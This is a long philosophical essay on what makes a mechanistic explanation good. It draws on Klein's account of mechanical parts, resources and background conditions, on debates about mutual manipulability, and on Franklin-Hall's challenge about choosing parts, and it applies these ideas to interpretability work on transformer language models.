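# What makes a mechanistic explanation good: persisting parts, modularity and functional decomposition

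## What a mechanistic explanation is, and what there is to explain in a neural network

A mechanistic explanation accounts for what a thing does by describing its parts, what each part does and how the parts are arranged. For example, a physiologist explains how a neuron passes on a signal by describing how receptors open, sodium rushes into the cell and small sacs at the far end release a chemical messenger. Since the 1990s, philosophers of science known as the "new mechanists" have tried to work out what such explanations consist of and what makes a good one, drawing mostly on cases from biology and neuroscience.

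More recently, researchers in artificial intelligence have looked for mechanisms inside neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, and an automatic training procedure sets those numbers, not an engineer. This makes the philosophers' question harder to avoid, because nobody made the parts of a trained network separately and then assembled them, as people do with a car. Researchers have to find out whether the network has any parts that could help explain its behaviour.

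### A car that starts badly

*Mechanisms, resources, and background conditions* (Klein, 2018) gives the example of an old car that is hard to start in the morning. The pump sends gasoline through the fuel line to the fuel rail, a pipe that feeds the injectors, and the injectors deliver it to the engine's chambers. A check valve in the rail should hold the pressure while the car is parked. But the car is too old for gasoline blended with ethanol, and the ethanol destroyed the valve. The rail now loses pressure overnight, so the engine is hard to start the next day.

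The hard start is the phenomenon, meaning the behaviour of the whole that someone wants to explain. The rail, the valve and the injectors are components because they belong to the mechanism responsible for it. Which parts count as components depends on the phenomenon. The stereo is in the same car but isn't a component of fuel delivery, though it would be a component if the question were why the car is noisy. Klein also lists four typical marks of a mechanical part: it persists, keeps its identity, interacts with few other parts and matters for what it does.

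Klein's story explains both how the trouble came about, through the damage the ethanol did, and how the car works, with a good start depending on pressure in the rail. Philosophers call the first kind of explanation *etiological* and the second *constitutive*. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with memory. Answering "How do children develop the capacity for episodic recall?" requires a developmental history, while answering "How do human beings encode episodic memories?" requires a description of working parts. A neural network's history is its training. Someone might explain a model's ability to translate Welsh by pointing to the Welsh in its training data without knowing anything about the computation that does the translating. The puzzles about parts arise mainly in constitutive explanations.

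### Mechanisms and laws

In 1996, Stuart Glennan gave what was arguably the first modern definition. He defined a mechanism underlying a behaviour as a complex system that produces the behaviour through the interaction of parts, under direct causal laws. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, gave activities the same standing as entities. They defined mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing one. For example, an injector is an entity, and delivering fuel is an activity. Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005), in *Explanation*, defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and the organisation of both. They claimed only that, in many cases in the life sciences, looking for an explanation means looking for the right mechanism.

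These definitions disagree about borderline cases. Requiring a mechanism to be "regular" excludes one that works only once, and requiring a "function" excludes one that serves no purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) reports broad agreement on a minimal definition without either requirement: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for that phenomenon.

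The definitions also differ greatly in what they require of parts. Glennan in 1996 required parts to be robust enough that, in principle, one could remove them and study their properties elsewhere. A check valve easily meets this condition, but the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms may not. James Woodward required that the generalisation governing each component be changeable independently of the others. The minimal definition drops both conditions but still requires organisation, which distinguishes a mechanism from a heap. Swapping grains of sand in a pile doesn't change its mass, but swapping the parts of a clock stops it.

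All of this was a reaction to the covering-law model, developed by Carl Hempel and other logical empiricists, on which explaining an event means deducing it from a law and a statement of the circumstances. But a deduction can fail to explain. Anyone can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the elevation of the sun, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. A falling barometer lets us predict a storm but does not help cause it. Similarly, the generalisation that Klein's car starts hard after a night on ethanol fuel is true and helps its owner plan the morning, but it does not explain why the car starts hard.

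The gas law fails in a different way. It relates the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas, so one can derive a balloon's expansion from the fact that somebody heated it. But if the question is how heat makes gases expand, this derivation only restates the regularity that needs explaining. The mechanistic answer is that heating raises the average kinetic energy of the molecules, so their collisions push harder on the balloon's wall. Mechanists can still accept that laws carry explanatory information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that "because it was heated" is a good etiological explanation of why this balloon grew, and one can give it without knowing anything about molecules.

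### What counts as a good one

A mechanistic explanation should be accurate. *When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) distinguishes "how-possibly" explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce the phenomenon, from "how-actually" explanations, which describe the mechanism that does. A how-possibly explanation can be wrong about a system's internals and still fit all of its observed behavior.

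A mechanistic explanation should also cite only what is relevant. *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) gives a helpful example. Suppose that whenever a chemical signal reaches a neuron, the cell membrane around the receptor trembles slightly, with no further effect. One could then write a model in which the signal leads to the trembling, which leads to an inflow of calcium at the far end of the neuron, which leads to the release of the neuron's own neurotransmitter. The trembling doesn't belong in the explanation, even though every correlation in the model is real, because the neuron would fire just as well without it.

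A mechanistic explanation can also have gaps. Craver criticizes models that leave crucial details "hidden behind filler terms", words that name a job without explaining how it is done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mechanists insist only that *some* detail about the insides is necessary, though critics have often read them as holding that more detail always makes a better explanation. How much detail is needed depends on the purpose. For example, a mechanic diagnosing a hard start doesn't need to know what alloy the fuel rail is made of.

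Finally, a good explanation helps answer questions about interventions, which are changes someone makes to one variable from outside to learn what depends on it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives Woodward's criterion: X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, with every other variable in the system held fixed. This test gives causation a direction. It doesn't count the barometer's falling needle as a cause of the storm, because forcing the needle down doesn't bring one. Similarly, anyone who understands the fuel system can predict how a new check valve would affect the morning start and how clamping the fuel line would affect a running engine.

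Franklin-Hall argues that standards like these do not yet separate good explanations from bad ones. She asks the reader to imagine a neuron cut into four thick slices from the receiving end to the sending end, each with at least two possible states. A signal changes the state of the first slice, which changes the second, and so on until the fourth releases the chemical messenger. This quarter-neuron model is nearly worthless as an explanation, even though it is true, its steps are causal, it runs from input to output, and it supports interventions, since blocking the second slice would stop the release. A model that tracked every atom in the cell would have the opposite problem, because its parts would be real but far too fine-grained.

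Mechanists reply that a model must divide the system into its natural parts and describe it at the right level. Franklin-Hall agrees, but objects that they have never explained in general terms how to identify those parts. She calls their standards "promissory notes". One might answer that working scientists can recognise good parts, and her own verdict against quarter-neurons does rest on explanatory practice. That answer has some force in neuroscience, which has a century of textbooks to draw on, but much less for a newly trained neural network.

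### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. These models take text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every token that could come next. The computation involves *weights*, which are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input, and *activations*, which the model computes anew for each input.

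The computation starts by turning each token into a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is in the thousands for a large model. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, and the crucial fact is that a layer does not replace a vector but adds to it. The running total at each position in the text is known as the *residual stream*. If h is the total so far, one layer does this, leaving aside a rescaling step:

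h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The vector at the top of the stack is therefore the original vector plus everything the components added to it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) single out this additive flow as one of the properties that make transformers amenable to mechanistic analysis, because it lets researchers ask what one component contributed.

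"Attn" stands for a set of *attention heads* that work in parallel, the only components that carry information from one position in the text to another. A head multiplies the residual stream by its weights to get three shorter vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the positions available to it and turns the scores into shares that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream, so positions whose keys match the query well contribute more.

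The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the position's vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each one, and compresses the result back to d numbers. The entries on the longer list are the network's *neurons*.

Early work treated neurons as the natural parts of a network. Many neurons turned out to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a person. Researchers have therefore largely moved to *features*. A feature is an internal unit, often a direction in the space of activations, that researchers take to stand for some property of the input. When a feature is a direction, they can measure it by projecting the activation vector onto that direction, and strengthen it by adding more of the direction to the vector.

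The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to more than one feature, is the *superposition* hypothesis, that a model encodes many more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions holds only d directions at right angles to one another, but it holds many more that are *nearly* at right angles. A network can use these directions to represent more features, with some interference between them, and each neuron then takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues are careful to call this a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because polysemanticity can arise even in a network with enough neurons for all its features.

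To recover features from the mixture, researchers train a second, smaller network known as a *sparse autoencoder*. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises bad reconstruction. The right-hand term, the sum of the absolute sizes of the entries in z, penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of z has its own direction in the decoder, which is a candidate feature. People or other language models then label the candidate after inspecting the inputs that activate it most. The method has extracted millions of candidates from large models. Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may play no causal role in the network's behaviour, and a label based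 on examples is not enough to determine whether a given one does.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's units and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. The best-known case involves *induction heads*. In the sequence A B C A B, a good guess at the next token is C, and the circuit needs two heads to predict it. In an early layer, one head adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of C carries information about the first B. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B uses that information to attend to C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

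This is a pleasing story, and the neuron with the trembling membrane shows why a pleasing story is not enough. The tests are interventions. In an *ablation*, researchers remove or neutralise a unit, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and see what changes. In *activation patching* they swap in the activation that the same unit had on a different input, usually an altered version of the original text. If M is some measure of the output, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, the effect of the unit is

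M(normal run) − M(run with the swapped activation)

A circuit is *necessary* for a behaviour if ablating it degrades the behaviour, and *sufficient* if it reproduces the behaviour while researchers overwrite everything outside it with activations from the altered text. Ablation has confirmed that induction heads contribute causally to a small model's use of repeated patterns. But according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, and it typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour. The rest may come from redundant pathways or from components that handle unusual cases.

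### Interpretability as a search for mechanisms

Researchers can observe a neural network far more completely than a brain. They can read every weight and activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and intervene wherever they like. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe, and they observe that such access does not by itself produce understanding. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that one could write out a language model in full as a single mathematical function, but the formula would not explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context. The formula is too detailed, like an atom-by-atom description of a neuron, whereas "it predicts the next token" is too coarse and only redescribes what the model does. A mechanistic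 explanation needs a level of description between the two, with parts of the right size.

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, conclude that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms. That means breaking a capacity down into simpler ones (decomposition), assigning these to places in the system (localisation) and building the system up again from the result (recomposition). Their main case is the image classifier InceptionV1, in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a circuit that detects curves. The circuit spans five early layers and some 50,000 weights, but a few sentences can describe how it works. Simple edge filters combine into short lines, and lines combine into curves. The team showed the neurons artificial curves in varying colours and fills, which ruled out the possibility that the neurons were responding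 to particular curved objects. A team member then set the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the explanation, and it responded to images much as the trained one did.

That last step is about as good as evidence gets in this field, since a badly mistaken account of the circuit would be unlikely to yield a working copy. But it is evidence only about curve detectors, and a detector in the early layers of an image classifier is a favourable place to start. Kästner and Crook hope for explanations that cover the entire functional structure of a trained system. Barez and colleagues describe one camp that wants a complete causal understanding of models and another that accepts partial knowledge if it helps to monitor or steer them.

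Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. The explanations must be about the model itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to real entities rather than convenient fictions, be falsifiable, and be causal-mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation causal-mechanistic if it gives a continuous chain from input to output "without any unexplained gaps". An explanation must predict the right outputs, and its intermediate steps must match the network's intermediate activations, a requirement they call explanatory faithfulness. They acknowledge that the project rests on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks arrive at when they generalise well.

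The requirement that an explanation leave no gaps is stricter than what philosophers of biology usually ask for. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, note that such an end-to-end standard excludes most early work in the area. It would exclude the account of induction heads, one of the field's best-known results, because they are only part of the path from input to output. A full account would also have to explain how the model recognises that the text repeats, and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting it.

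Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic" in use. The narrow technical sense covers work that uncovers causal mechanisms between a network's input and its output, at the level of internal representations. The broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals, causal or not. The other two senses are cultural. One covers any work from a particular community, which grew up around Olah's circuits work and concern for AI safety, and the other covers all interpretability research. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels a classification depends on. Its users then took the term from vision to language, where an older community was already doing similar work under other names. A paper can therefore be called mechanistic because of who wrote it, even if it contains no mechanistic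 explanation.

The narrow technical sense comes closest to what Machamer, Darden and Craver had in mind, but it leaves out their concern with what counts as a part. Saphra and Wiegreffe define a causal mechanism as a function that turns some of a model's variables into others. To keep explanations usably short, they turn to causal abstraction, in which a simpler causal model gives the right result for every matching intervention on the detailed one. Neither idea restricts the choice of variables. One could divide a transformer into four thick blocks of layers, treat each block's output as a single variable, and have a true causal account of the network from end to end, even though the blocks are as arbitrary as Franklin-Hall's quarter-neuron.

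## How parts differ from resources and background conditions

A system contains many things that have nothing to do with how it works. Klein imagines a wombat that crawls into the engine bay of a car and goes to sleep. The wombat interacts with the engine, but nobody would call it a component. The engine also needs lubricating oil, a tolerable air temperature and normal gravity, but people explaining how it runs usually mention none of them. These are background conditions, which the mechanism needs but which stay constant and don't explain its behaviour.

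Any theory of causal explanation has to separate causes from background conditions. We say that striking the match caused the fire, although the fire also needed oxygen. Klein sets this general problem aside because it has already attracted a lot of attention, and turns to one that is specific to mechanists and arguably harder. In the general problem, we already have a list of causes and have to decide which of them to prefer. Mechanists explain what a whole does by citing things inside it, so they have to draw up the list first, and the wombat example shows that not everything inside the whole belongs on it.

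### The mutual manipulability test

The best-known way to draw up the list comes from Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. Write S for the whole and ψ-ing for what it does, and write X for a candidate component and φ-ing for what the candidate does. According to Craver, X's φ-ing is a component in the mechanism for S's ψ-ing if:

1. X is part of S;
2. some intervention on X's φ-ing changes S's ψ-ing; and
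3. some intervention on S's ψ-ing changes X's φ-ing.

Fuel injectors pass the test because changing their speed changes how the engine runs, and speeding up the engine speeds them up. The wombat fails because running the engine has no reliable effect on it and poking it has no consistent effect on the engine. Oil crudely meets the second condition, since an engine without oil breaks down, but it fails the third because pressing the gas pedal doesn't affect whether there is oil.

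*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the test with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. An experimenter can check the second condition by removing a sensory neuron called ALML to see whether the worm still backs away, or by stimulating the neuron with a current to see whether that makes the worm back away. To check the third, the experimenter taps the worm's head and records from the neuron.

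Passing the test is enough to make something a component, but Craver never said that every component must pass. He held that something is irrelevant if it fails both the second and third conditions, and that the matter is undecided if it fails only one. So, strictly speaking, the test leaves open whether the oil is a component.

### Intervening on a whole

Craver took his notion of an intervention from Woodward, who requires that an intervention on one variable affect a second variable only through the first. If a drug lowers blood pressure and also causes drowsiness directly, giving people the drug can't show that low blood pressure makes them drowsy.

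Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), argue that nobody can satisfy the third condition while respecting this requirement. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when someone touches it. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in those cells drops, their tissue collapses, and the leaf folds. To show that the potassium release is a component, one would have to intervene on the folding and see the release change. Touching the plant seems to do this. But the folding can't change unless something in the parts changes too, so anything that causes the one must also cause the other. If I is the touch, ψ the folding and φ the release, there are three ways to arrange the causes:

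I → ψ → φ

I → φ → ψ

ψ ← I → φ

In the first arrangement the whole causes its own part, and in the second the part causes the whole. Most mechanists reject both, because a cause must be distinct from its effect, and the release is part of the folding. In the third, the touch affects the release by a route that bypasses the folding, which Woodward's requirement forbids. The same argument applies to every mechanism. Baumgartner and Gebharter read Craver's conditions as necessary as well as sufficient, so they conclude that, by his test, nothing is a component of anything.

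Craver and colleagues reject this reading, and Craver's wording supports them. But the objection remains, because a sufficient condition that nothing can meet is useless. The philosopher Bert Leuridan responds by accepting that parts and wholes cause each other, but few mechanists have followed him. Baumgartner and Gebharter instead treat the difficulty as evidence. They call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes the whole and its parts along separate routes. They argue that if a part and a whole are mutually manipulable and interventions on the whole are fat-handed, the best available explanation is that the part helps to constitute the whole.

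Craver and colleagues reply by changing the description of the experiment. They describe the worm's behaviour as a process that starts with an input, the tap (ψ_in), and finishes with an output, the backward movement (ψ_out). An experimenter who seems to intervene on the whole is really setting the input:

I → ψ_in → … → φ → … → ψ_out

Nothing in this chain causes a part of itself. On this account, the experiments on the worm test three ordinary causal claims. Silencing the neuron keeps the worm from reversing normally after a tap to the head. Stimulating the neuron directly makes the worm reverse. And when a tap makes the worm reverse, the neuron fires first. Together, these results show that the neuron's firing lies causally between the tap and the reversal. Craver and colleagues argue that being a component just is being causally between in this sense.

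They add that the neuron must be doing the same thing in all the experiments. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter then gets the worm to turn by driving the neuron steadily at 80 spikes per second. Both experiments "activate" the neuron, but they don't show that the bursts contribute to the turning. The experiments must also change the neuron by overlapping amounts. Extreme stimulation can kill the ALML neuron, but brushing the worm with a hair never will, so we can't use the neuron's death to explain how the worm responds to a brush. Researchers who study neural networks need the same caution, because they can easily push an activation far beyond any value it takes on real text.

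This exchange continues. In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (2025), Baumgartner and Casini deny that the revised account preserves the spirit of the original, which was meant to explain constitution as a non-causal relation.

### Fuel for memory

Klein objects instead that the test gives a puzzling result even if it is coherent. Forming a long-term memory uses glucose, most of which comes from glycogen stored in astrocytes, cells that support neurons. Forming memories depletes the glycogen, and depleting the glycogen experimentally causes amnesia. Older people often have both memory problems and lower glucose levels, and glucose supplements improve their memory. So astrocytic glycogen passes the test for being a component in the mechanism of memory formation. Yet it seems odd to list it next to synapses and receptors, because it looks like the fuel the mechanism runs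 on.

The revised test doesn't exclude glycogen. Glycogen seems to fail the experiment that stimulates a component directly, because extra glucose doesn't create a memory when there is nothing to remember. But passing the test is only sufficient for being a component, so failing it doesn't show that something isn't one. Many uncontroversial parts would fail in the same way, since opening a fuel injector, for example, doesn't make a parked car run.

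Klein accepts that glycogen is a component. His solution is to distinguish two kinds of component, mechanical parts and resources, using four marks.

A mechanical part *persists*. An engine's injectors are there the whole time it is running. When a part doesn't last, its failure often explains what went wrong, as with the O-ring that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. A resource doesn't need to persist, and using it often destroys it, as when an engine burns gasoline.

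A mechanical part *keeps its identity* through a series of activities. Klein's explanation of the hard start works only if the valve that the ethanol damaged is the same valve that leaks overnight. Portions of a resource, by contrast, are roughly interchangeable. A car factory can use any ingots of steel, as long as it has enough. Klein notes that language roughly follows this distinction, since we count valves but measure gasoline.

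A mechanical part is what Klein calls "causally conservative": it interacts with few other components, and in few ways. In an engine, the fuel rail interacts only with the fuel line and the injectors. Resources are "causally promiscuous", meaning many components can use them. For example, the coolant that keeps the engine from overheating also heats the passenger compartment. When only a few components can use a resource, this is often because something controls access to it, as an operating system does with a computer's memory.

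Finally, a mechanical part matters for what it does, and explanations often leave out what it is made of, even when the choice of material is limited. Only a few elements will work in a catalytic converter, for example, but someone can explain what the converter contributes without naming them. The composition of a resource usually does matter. Gasoline containing ethanol was similar enough to ordinary gasoline to run Klein's car, but the small difference ruined the valve.

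The table compares both kinds of component with background conditions. Klein's own table leaves out persistence, perhaps because it is awkward to apply to background conditions. For example, the supply of oxygen around a flame can stay constant while the flame uses up individual molecules.

| | Mechanical part | Resource | Background condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | The same item lasts through the activity | Portions may be used up or transformed | The condition stays constant |
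| Individual identity | Matters | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter |
| Interactions | Few | Many | Many |
| Composition | Usually irrelevant | Relevant | Relevant |
| Varies during the activity | Yes | Yes | No |
| Specific effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systematic effect | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mutually manipulable with the whole | Yes | Yes | No |

A cause has a *specific* effect, in Woodward's sense, if its many possible values correspond roughly one to one with different values of the effect. It has a *systematic* effect if changing it changes the phenomenon in well-defined ways, whereas the failure of a background condition just makes the phenomenon break down.

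Glycogen counts as a resource. Its level varies, and within a certain range, greater depletion causes a greater memory deficit. It is easy to mistake for a background condition because many processes draw on it, no other substance will readily do instead, and only the total amount matters. Klein gives more weight to the variation and its graded effect on memory because those are the features that matter for explanation.

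### Explanations that cite resources

Running out of gasoline can explain why a car stopped just as well as a broken valve can. Computer memory is a subtler example of a resource that explains behavior. Main memory can be orders of magnitude slower to access than the small cache inside the processor, so programmers often tune low-level code to avoid it. The difference between the two kinds of memory may explain most of a program's performance. Resources can also explain why two mechanisms have different parts. Diesel engines have heavier combustion chambers than gasoline engines and no spark plugs, because diesel ignites differently.

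Two mechanisms can also compete for one resource. Klein describes an irrigation system and a hydroelectric generator that draw on the same river, so growing more cotton leads to more brownouts. Craver holds that it makes sense to compare the levels of two things only if some mechanism contains them both, so there is no point in asking whether a person's heart is at a different level from a car's water pump. Klein agrees that one can explain the generator without explaining the irrigation system. But explaining why the brownouts follow the cotton requires recognising that the same river appears in both explanations. He concludes that mechanists can't work only with separate, local decompositions.

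Resources also affect what counts as evidence for a part. Klein takes an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. A patient with brain damage might still be able to spell regular words such as "mint" and regular made-up words such as "blint", but not irregular words such as "yacht". This pattern, in which one ability is lost and another survives, is called a single dissociation. It doesn't by itself show that the brain has a separate process for irregular words and that the patient has lost it.

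Shallice points out that irregular words might just be harder to spell. A single process could handle all spelling and rely on a general resource such as working memory. Suppose that spelling "mint" takes three units of this resource and spelling "yacht" takes six. An injury that reduces a patient's supply from ten units to four would leave the patient able to spell "mint" but not "yacht", without destroying any process specific to irregular words.

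This is why neuropsychologists value *double* dissociations, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern. Some patients can spell familiar words, including irregular ones, but not made-up words. In the imaginary example, a shortage of the resource couldn't produce this pattern if "yacht" always takes more of it than "blint", because anyone with enough to spell "yacht" would also have enough to spell "blint". Two patients with opposite patterns are therefore much better evidence for two processes than one patient is.

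The same reasoning applies to ablation in neural networks. Suppose that removing a group of neurons ruins a model's long multiplications but not its short ones. This alone doesn't show whether the neurons carry out a step that only long multiplication needs or supply capacity that every calculation uses and long ones use more of.

### How firm the distinction is

The first of Klein's two qualifications is that the marks are "diagnostic rather than definitive". They tend to go together, but a particular part or resource may lack some of them. The ballast that keeps a ship upright resembles a part because it mostly persists and almost any heavy material will do. But the crew can add or remove ballast, and it mostly does nothing except provide weight. Klein sees no obvious answer to whether it is a part or a resource, and thinks the answer matters little because the explanation is so simple.

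Kalewold (2021), in *On the Activities and Parts of the Mechanisms of Life*, describes a virus that infects bacteria and stays dormant as long as molecules called cI occupy six sites on its DNA. These molecules often come loose, but there are so many of them that another soon takes the empty place. If their concentration falls, the virus starts to reproduce and bursts its host. Kalewold considers treating the high concentration as a background condition, as an activity, or as a property that enables the molecules to bind, and finds all three unsatisfactory. The concentration makes too specific a difference to be a background condition, yet most of the molecules are doing nothing at any given time.

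Klein's category of resources seems to fit cI better. Its bulk concentration matters, any cI molecule can replace any other, and a molecule of a different shape wouldn't work. The fit isn't perfect, because Klein describes parts as things that act and resources as things that are acted on, and cI also promotes its own production. He concedes that systems with feedback can do both at once.

The second qualification is that the classification depends on what we want to explain and over what timescale. Kidneys are parts for an anatomist, who studies each one in its place, but a resource for a butcher, who sells them by the pound. A mechanic can treat engine oil as a background condition over a week, but over longer periods the oil degrades with use and behaves more like a resource. Klein argues that this relativity is harmless as long as the classification is clear within each explanation. That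 seems right, since the choice of components already depends on the phenomenon being explained.

### Whether the marks pick out good parts

Klein's marks do not answer Franklin-Hall's complaint that mechanists can't tell good parts from arbitrary ones such as quarter-neurons, because quarter-neurons have all four marks of a mechanical part. Each of her four slices persists while the neuron fires, and the slice that receives the signal is the same one that passes it on. Each interacts directly only with its neighbours, and the model includes nothing about what any of them is made of. Choosing a phenomenon doesn't rule out quarter-neurons either, because the quarter-neuron model and the textbook model explain the same one. The marks help to sort components into parts and resources only after somebody has decided where to divide the system.

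Mutual manipulability doesn't show this either. Franklin-Hall points out that stimulating a quarter of a neuron can make the whole neuron release its chemical messenger, that damaging that quarter can prevent the release, and that exposing the whole neuron to a signal changes the state of every quarter. Causal betweenness has the same weakness, since each quarter lies on the path from input to output.

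She also considers four requirements from Craver's work. Scientists should be able to detect a component with independent devices and use it to change other things, and the component should exist under normal conditions and have a stable cluster of properties. Quarter-neurons easily meet the first three. An electron microscope, for instance, shows how dense the material is in different places, but scientists have to decide which regions count as parts.

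Stability looks more promising, but we still need to decide how much of it a part should have. If a little is enough, quarter-neurons qualify. If good parts are the *most* stable ones, only the basic particles of physics qualify, which rules out proteins because they fall apart outside a narrow range of acidity. As a compromise, Franklin-Hall tries requiring that the properties of a part that underlie the phenomenon be stable under all the conditions in which the phenomenon is stable. A quarter-neuron still qualifies, because although it changes in many ways as conditions change, it keeps its ability to pass on the signal for as long as the neuron works.

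Deferring to scientists' own choice of parts doesn't help either. Franklin-Hall compares this to saying that a species is whatever taxonomists call a species, which may be true but doesn't explain what the taxonomists are getting right.

Klein's paper contains the beginnings of a better answer. He asks why we treat an insulated wire as one part of a circuit when only the copper core carries the current, and answers that insulated wires turn up in a great many circuits. He suggests that mechanistic explanation is valuable because it lets scientists draw on components that also appear in other explanations, and quarter-neurons appear in no others.

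Kalewold develops a similar idea into a reply to Franklin-Hall. He argues that a good part has properties that enable it to do something, does at least one thing in the mechanism, and belongs to an "explanatory mosaic", a network of explanations that support one another. Biologists can explain how neurons evolved, how they develop in an embryo and what advantage they give an animal, but they have no similar explanations for quarter-neurons. Franklin-Hall's slices are actually alternatives to the parts *inside* a neuron, such as ion channels, but the same reply applies because ion channels also help to explain the heartbeat and have their own evolutionary history.

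Defining good parts as those that appear in many mechanisms is circular if mechanisms are themselves defined as being made of good parts. Kalewold avoids this by including explanations that aren't mechanistic, such as accounts of how feathers evolved as the follicles that produce them changed. This works well in biology, where organisms share ancestors and many explanations are available. Separately trained neural networks don't share ancestors in this way, so an attention head or a feature would have to qualify as a good part by other criteria, such as appearing in the explanations of many behaviours or in many models.

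## Parts that persist through the activity

Klein's first two marks of a mechanical part, that it persists and that it keeps its identity, are distinct, though easy to confuse. A system can have a part of the right kind throughout an activity without it being the same part. If a mechanic had fitted a new check valve to the hard-starting car every evening, the rail would always have had a valve. But the ethanol in last week's fuel could no longer explain this morning's hard start, because the valve exposed to it would have been replaced.

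The requirement of identity is often easy to miss because explanations usually describe types of mechanism. A repair manual describes how a fuel rail works without specifying which one. Identity matters when a part still shows the effects of something that happened to it earlier, such as damage or wear. Otherwise, a duplicate could replace it halfway through and the explanation would still hold. In either case, the part must be present and in working order. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, kills by blocking sodium channels, which are still in the membrane but no longer let sodium through.

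Klein requires only that a part persist over the timescale of the behaviour being explained. An injector that wears out after ten years lasts long enough to be part of an explanation of how the engine ran this morning.

### Organisms that replace their parts

Unlike a car, which keeps most of its parts for years, an organism continually rebuilds itself. The receptor proteins at a synapse typically last for days or weeks, while a memory that depends on that synapse can last for decades. Process philosophers, including John Dupré and Daniel Nicholson, take this turnover as a reason to think of living things as processes. On this view, an organism is like a whirlpool, which keeps its shape only because water keeps moving through it. Bich and Bechtel (2021), in *Mechanism, autonomy and biological explanation*, summarise the resulting complaint that the new mechanists reify mechanisms and parts,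 treating them as fixed entities.

Nicholson (2012), in *The concept of mechanism in biology*, traces the trouble to an ambiguity in the word "mechanism". Biologists sometimes use it for the workings of a machine-like system, a stable assembly of parts that operate together with a predetermined outcome. More often, they use it for a step-by-step explanation of how a causal process produces something. For example, "the rotary mechanism of ATP synthase" refers to the engine-like structure of an enzyme, while "the mechanism of ATP synthesis" refers to the steps by which cells make ATP, their main fuel. Nicholson argues that Craver, Darden and Bechtel treat step-by-step explanations as if they were machines. He thinks these explanations are better understood as heuristic models used to pick out particular causal relations.

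If Nicholson is right, the demand for lasting parts may be a habit carried over from explaining clocks and steam engines. Even so, a sequence of steps usually needs something that lasts from one step to the next. The enzyme, for example, has to hold together while it turns. Nicholson's distinction is a good reason not to assume that parts last as long as the organism, but Klein never assumed they do.

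Bich and Bechtel reply to the process philosophers that many mechanists already regard mechanisms as dynamic and transitory. Glennan, for instance, has written about "ephemeral" mechanisms, which come together once and then disappear. In a traffic accident, for example, the pedestrian, the van and the wet road don't form a lasting system, but their interaction still explains the injury. The arrangement is short-lived, although the pedestrian and the van had both existed for years. In the dormant virus, by contrast, the arrangement lasts while individual cI molecules come and go. Glennan therefore relaxes the requirement of stable organisation, but he doesn't show that a mechanism can do without persisting parts.

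The better answer to the process objection is that persistence is relative to a timescale. A receptor that lasts a week is effectively permanent for a signal that takes a few thousandths of a second, but not for a memory that lasts thirty years. To explain that memory, we have to cite something longer-lived, such as the strength of the connection, and then explain what maintains it while the proteins are replaced. Bich and Bechtel think mechanists have neglected this second task. Organisms contain mechanisms that build and repair other mechanisms, and further mechanisms that control the building and repair. We therefore have to explain why an organism's parts persist, rather than take it for granted as we can with a car.

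This answer assumes that the phenomenon has a definite duration, but some phenomena don't. Bechtel cites Shimon Marom's finding that the effects of a single nerve impulse on its own neuron fade according to a power law, a curve with no characteristic timescale. The effects have no definite end, so nothing in the neuron determines how long its parts need to last. Bechtel holds that researchers decide when a phenomenon begins and ends according to what they want to know. Accepting this seems to weaken the persistence requirement only slightly, because someone who asks about the first few milliseconds can still find parts that last that long.

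### What lasts in a transformer

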